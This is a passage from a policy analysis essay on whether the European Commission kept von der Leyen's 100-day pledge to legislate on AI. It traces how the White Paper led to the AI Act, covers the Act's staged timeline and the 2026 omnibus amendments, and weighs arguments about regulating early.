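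Kayser-Bril thought the promise was broken. He wrote that von der Leyen had announced plans to regulate AI within 100 days, and that on day 80, "short of regulation, she presented a white paper". Before the White Paper was published, lawyers writing on Mondaq had also said that it fell short of the binding legislation she had announced. Twenty days remained, but the work programme had already ruled out a draft law in that time. The Commission had classed the White Paper as non-legislative and wrote in it that a law "may be needed", so it is hard to describe the document as putting one forward.

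The climate law strengthens this case. Von der Leyen had promised it within 100 days too, and the Commission proposed it in early March 2020, so she could mean an actual draft when she set that deadline for a law. But the climate law was simpler to prepare. Its core was a single target, climate neutrality by 2050, and the work programme lists no impact assessment for it. An AI law had to define AI, sort its uses by risk and divide duties between developers and users.

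That difference is the best argument for missing the deadline. In January, the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky asked Vestager how the Commission would identify high-risk applications, on which the whole plan depended, and she replied, "We don't have an answer yet". The Commission had also floated a ban on facial recognition and dropped it within weeks. A draft law in March would have fixed its position on both questions before the public had commented. Access Partnership had warned in 2019 that the EU might regulate too soon and hold back innovation, since many AI technologies had only just reached the market. Some critics think even the eventual law came too fast. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulate fast, figure out the details later* (2025) traces the urgency to von der Leyen's pledge and says people were still seeking clarity about the rules in 2025.

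The need for consultation and an impact assessment was a good reason to miss the 100-day deadline, but it doesn't show that the Commission kept von der Leyen's promise. The need was also foreseeable, since the Commission's own rules already called for both when she made the pledge.

### Whose wording counts?

The disagreement is about which version of the promise to apply. Von der Leyen promised to "put forward legislation", and the White Paper was not legislation, so by her wording the Commission broke the promise.

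Vestager kept the promise as she had worded it, which was an "intention" to put forward "proposals developing the European approach". The White Paper's subtitle is "A European approach to excellence and trust", and in its conclusion the Commission asks for comments on "concrete proposals for a European approach". The Commission also described the original pledge in weaker terms. In the introduction, it says that von der Leyen announced a "coordinated European approach" in her political guidelines, but not that she promised legislation.

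Von der Leyen's wording is the better standard for judging whether the promise was kept, because Parliament had that version before it when it elected her, and Vestager did not dispute it at her own hearing. Vestager could fairly say that she had never promised a draft law in writing, but the Commission as a whole could not.

Von der Leyen's Commission may not have made even "proposals" within its first 100 days. In its own account of the period, published on 6 March 2020, it presented the digital strategy as a path towards trustworthy AI, "with proposals to come by the end of the year".

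## Did the promise shape the AI Act, and was it wise to start early?

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 507 days after it took office and more than 13 months after the 100-day deadline. Parliament and the Council took another three years to adopt it, and its main duties on high-risk AI still do not apply.

### From proposal to law

The proposal sorted AI by risk. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) counts four bans: two on manipulating people, one on "social scoring" by public authorities, and one, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. High-risk AI would stay legal, but its providers would have to meet requirements much like those in the White Paper and show compliance before selling it. For chatbots and some other systems, the main duty was to tell people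 they were dealing with AI.

The Commission replaced the White Paper's two-part test for high-risk AI. Under the Act, a system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside testing, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit.

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of almost continuous talks, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that break one of its bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

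Its rules apply in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
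| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last three dates come from the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. They took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August.

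The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official European standards, so without them companies have to work out for themselves what "accurate" or "representative" means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Besides moving dates, the omnibus took machinery out of the Act's direct scope and let the Commission limit the Act where other product laws already contain similar requirements for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

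### Would there have been a law without the pledge?

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), published with the draft law, states that the proposal "delivers on the political commitment by President von der Leyen" to put forward legislation. It restores the word "legislation", which the White Paper's version of the pledge had left out, but omits the 100 days. In both documents, the Commission mentioned only the part of the promise that it had fulfilled.

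Governments often present bills as promises kept, so the memorandum's mention of the promise is weak evidence of why the bill exists. The memorandum lists other reasons too. In 2017, national leaders had called for a "sense of urgency" about AI and other trends. In February 2019, governments asked for a review of existing laws. In October 2020, Parliament passed a resolution that included the full text of a regulation it wanted the Commission to propose. Some member states were also considering their own rules, which could have split the single market.

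The Commission was moving towards regulation before von der Leyen made her pledge. Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reports that when the Commission endorsed the ethics guidelines in April 2019, it gave itself a year to see whether companies followed them or regulation was necessary. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace the first public hint of a law like the AI Act to "a cryptic few sentences" in a Commission paper for a leaders' meeting in Sibiu, Romania, in May 2019.

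The High-Level Expert Group published a second, less famous report on 26 June. It called for new legal safeguards, a "risk-based approach", and precaution where AI posed unacceptable risks. Von der Leyen made her pledge 20 days later. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, write of the report, "Whether a catalyst or not, we will never know". Smuha had coordinated the group and Yeung was a member, so readers might have expected them to claim more credit.

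Some of these other pressures were not independent of the pledge, however. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who worked on the Act, says that Parliament began preparing for AI legislation in response to the urgency von der Leyen had expressed (Lin 2024, *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a collection of interviews and essays). If he is right, Parliament's 2020 resolutions were partly an effect of the pledge and not purely a rival explanation. The pledge was not their only cause, since Parliament had already asked for a law on robotics in 2017.

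In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, says the Commission decided in 2019 to regulate AI and calls the White Paper the first step. In IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, he says the motive was the need for common rules across the single market. He does not mention the pledge in either interview, though his date fits it.

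The EU would probably have passed some law on AI anyway, but perhaps later or in a narrower form. In April 2019 the Commission was still waiting to see whether voluntary guidelines would work, and the pledge made it much harder to conclude that they had worked. The Commission was still considering non-binding measures in 2020, but by the time it finished its impact assessment, even the mildest option was a law setting up a voluntary labelling scheme. The pledge may explain that change, but so may the consultation, in which most respondents saw gaps in the law or wanted new legislation.

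There is much less evidence that Vestager's hearing shaped the Act. The memorandum, both academic histories and Ide-Kostic trace the Act to von der Leyen's promise, not to what Vestager told MEPs in October. The hearing may have mattered politically, since the internal market committee questioned her and later shared the lead on the Act in Parliament. But she had promised less than von der Leyen, and nobody who wrote the law cites her answers as a reason for it.

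### Following one answer into the Act

The best test is Vestager's exchange with Alexandra Geese about discrimination, because the Act contains rules on both of the remedies she discussed.

| Text | Biased data | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, April 2019 | Avoid unfair bias and check the quality of training data | People should be able to oversee and overrule a system |
| Vestager's hearing, October 2019 | Design the bias out | Use people to correct bias that developers have not designed out |
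| White Paper, February 2020 | Use data representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination | For example, have a person approve a refusal of benefits |
| AI Act, 2024 | Article 10 | Article 14 |

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI to use relevant and sufficiently representative data. Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

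The AI Act's high-risk rules are a much fuller answer than Geese got at the hearing. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications would have to check whether its training data reflects years of hiring mostly men. It would also have to let a recruiter overrule the software's ranking.

Vestager's answer and the AI Act resemble each other because both drew on the ethics guidelines. Both ideas in her answer were in the guidelines six months before she spoke, and she cited the guidelines when she answered. The European Commission says in its *Explanatory Memorandum* that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI were also "derived from" them. Mazzini adds that the drafters followed "the latest thinking at the time", and he points to Amazon's biased recruitment tool as a reason for treating hiring as high-risk.

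Evidence that the hearing influenced the Act would have to be an idea that first appeared at the hearing and later in the law. The closest candidate is Vestager's treatment of human oversight as a fallback for when developers fail to remove bias. The Act instead requires both human oversight and measures against bias from every provider of high-risk AI, however clean the data.

Later negotiations also changed the wording of Article 10. The Commission's draft required data to be "free of errors and complete", which few real datasets are. The final version requires this only "to the best extent possible".

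Geese had asked about "algorithmic systems as a whole", but most of them fall outside these two articles because they are not high-risk. The articles will apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027, more than eight years after she asked.

### Did starting early give Europe an advantage?

Mazzini argued in 2024 that Europe had gained a "first-mover advantage". Companies that want to sell in a large market have to follow its rules, and other governments look at an existing law before they write their own. When negotiators reached their deal on the Act in December 2023, Vestager defended it by saying it would give companies legal certainty and so help innovation.

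The evidence of influence abroad is mixed, and on some points the influence ran the other way. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Lin's journal that they aligned the Act's definitions with those of the OECD and the United States. Mazzini says that President Biden's October 2023 executive order played a key role in the decision to identify the riskiest general-purpose models by the computing power used to train them. The Act has not brought about a global agreement either. In November 2026 the EU was renewing its push for one after failing to win over President Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

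A better argument for starting early is that the EU had a law when it needed one. Uuk, whose newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Without the Act, the Commission would have had to rely much more on the companies' goodwill.

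But negotiators added the Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models after the Commission made its proposal. Although the Commission had not foreseen the problem, the early start helped because there was already a bill to add the rules to.

### The models the first draft left out

General-purpose models did not fit the Commission's original design well, because it judged a system by its intended purpose. A program for sorting job applications has an obvious purpose. A large language model can sort applications, tutor a child or write computer code, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants it for.

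Ide-Kostic writes that neither the Commission's draft of April 2021 nor the report that Parliament's special committee on AI completed in March 2022 dealt with general-purpose models. In his account, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was the main reason this changed. Tudorache remembers Parliament's negotiators starting to discuss these models somewhat earlier. The final Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and further duties to assess and manage risks for those that pose a "systemic risk".

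It is hard to blame anyone at the 2019 hearing for missing this gap, which was easier to see by 2021. That July, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that companies could try to get around the ban on manipulative AI by selling general-purpose systems for customers to reconfigure.

Mazzini has become one of the Act's harshest critics. "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created," he told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025, as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. He wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies" or change it substantially. He doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all and would have preferred to close specific gaps in the law.

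His view carries weight because he is criticising his own work. But the time pressure he describes had little to do with the 100-day pledge. It began when ChatGPT was released, a week before the Council finished its draft, and grew as the 2024 European elections approached. He mostly objects that the EU finished the law too fast, not that it started too soon.

Other critics object to the parts the Commission did write early. A lawyer at Freshfields told Lin's journal that the Act was premature and that probably nobody could comply with it fully. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for the high-risk rules to be suspended until their drawbacks were better understood. Silicon Continent cites an American entrepreneur with a personalised tutoring product who said he would stay out of Europe because of the Act. One founder's plans are weak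 evidence of the law's overall cost, but Mazzini also worries that small companies will struggle with rules that large ones can afford to follow.

Smuha and Yeung, by contrast, think the Act protects people too weakly, because it treats AI like an ordinary product and leaves providers to do much of the checking themselves. Starting later would not necessarily have settled that disagreement, because it is about how much protection people need and who should provide it.

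The Commission was right to start work in 2019, but the 100-day deadline was a mistake. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft's impact assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a substantially revised version only in March 2021, a year after the promised deadline. A draft law written by March 2020 would have had to skip that check or would probably have failed it.

The critics' strongest evidence is the missing standards, which show that lawmakers set compliance deadlines before companies had the tools to meet them. Still, the Commission did not ask for the standards until May 2023, two years after it proposed the law, and it could have asked sooner without delaying the Act.

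### Another 100 days

Henna Virkkunen of Finland took over the Commission's digital policy in December 2024, at the start of von der Leyen's second term. She also had a 100-day promise on AI to deliver, which was to give start-ups and industry access to supercomputers through "AI Factories", centres that offer AI developers computing power and support. The EU's supercomputing body chose the first seven sites within days of her taking office.

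This promise was much easier to keep within 100 days because the EU already had a supercomputing programme with a budget, and Virkkunen did not need a new law to choose sites. But choosing a site does not give start-ups computing time on a new machine, so whether the promise was kept also depended on what the Commission counted as delivery.
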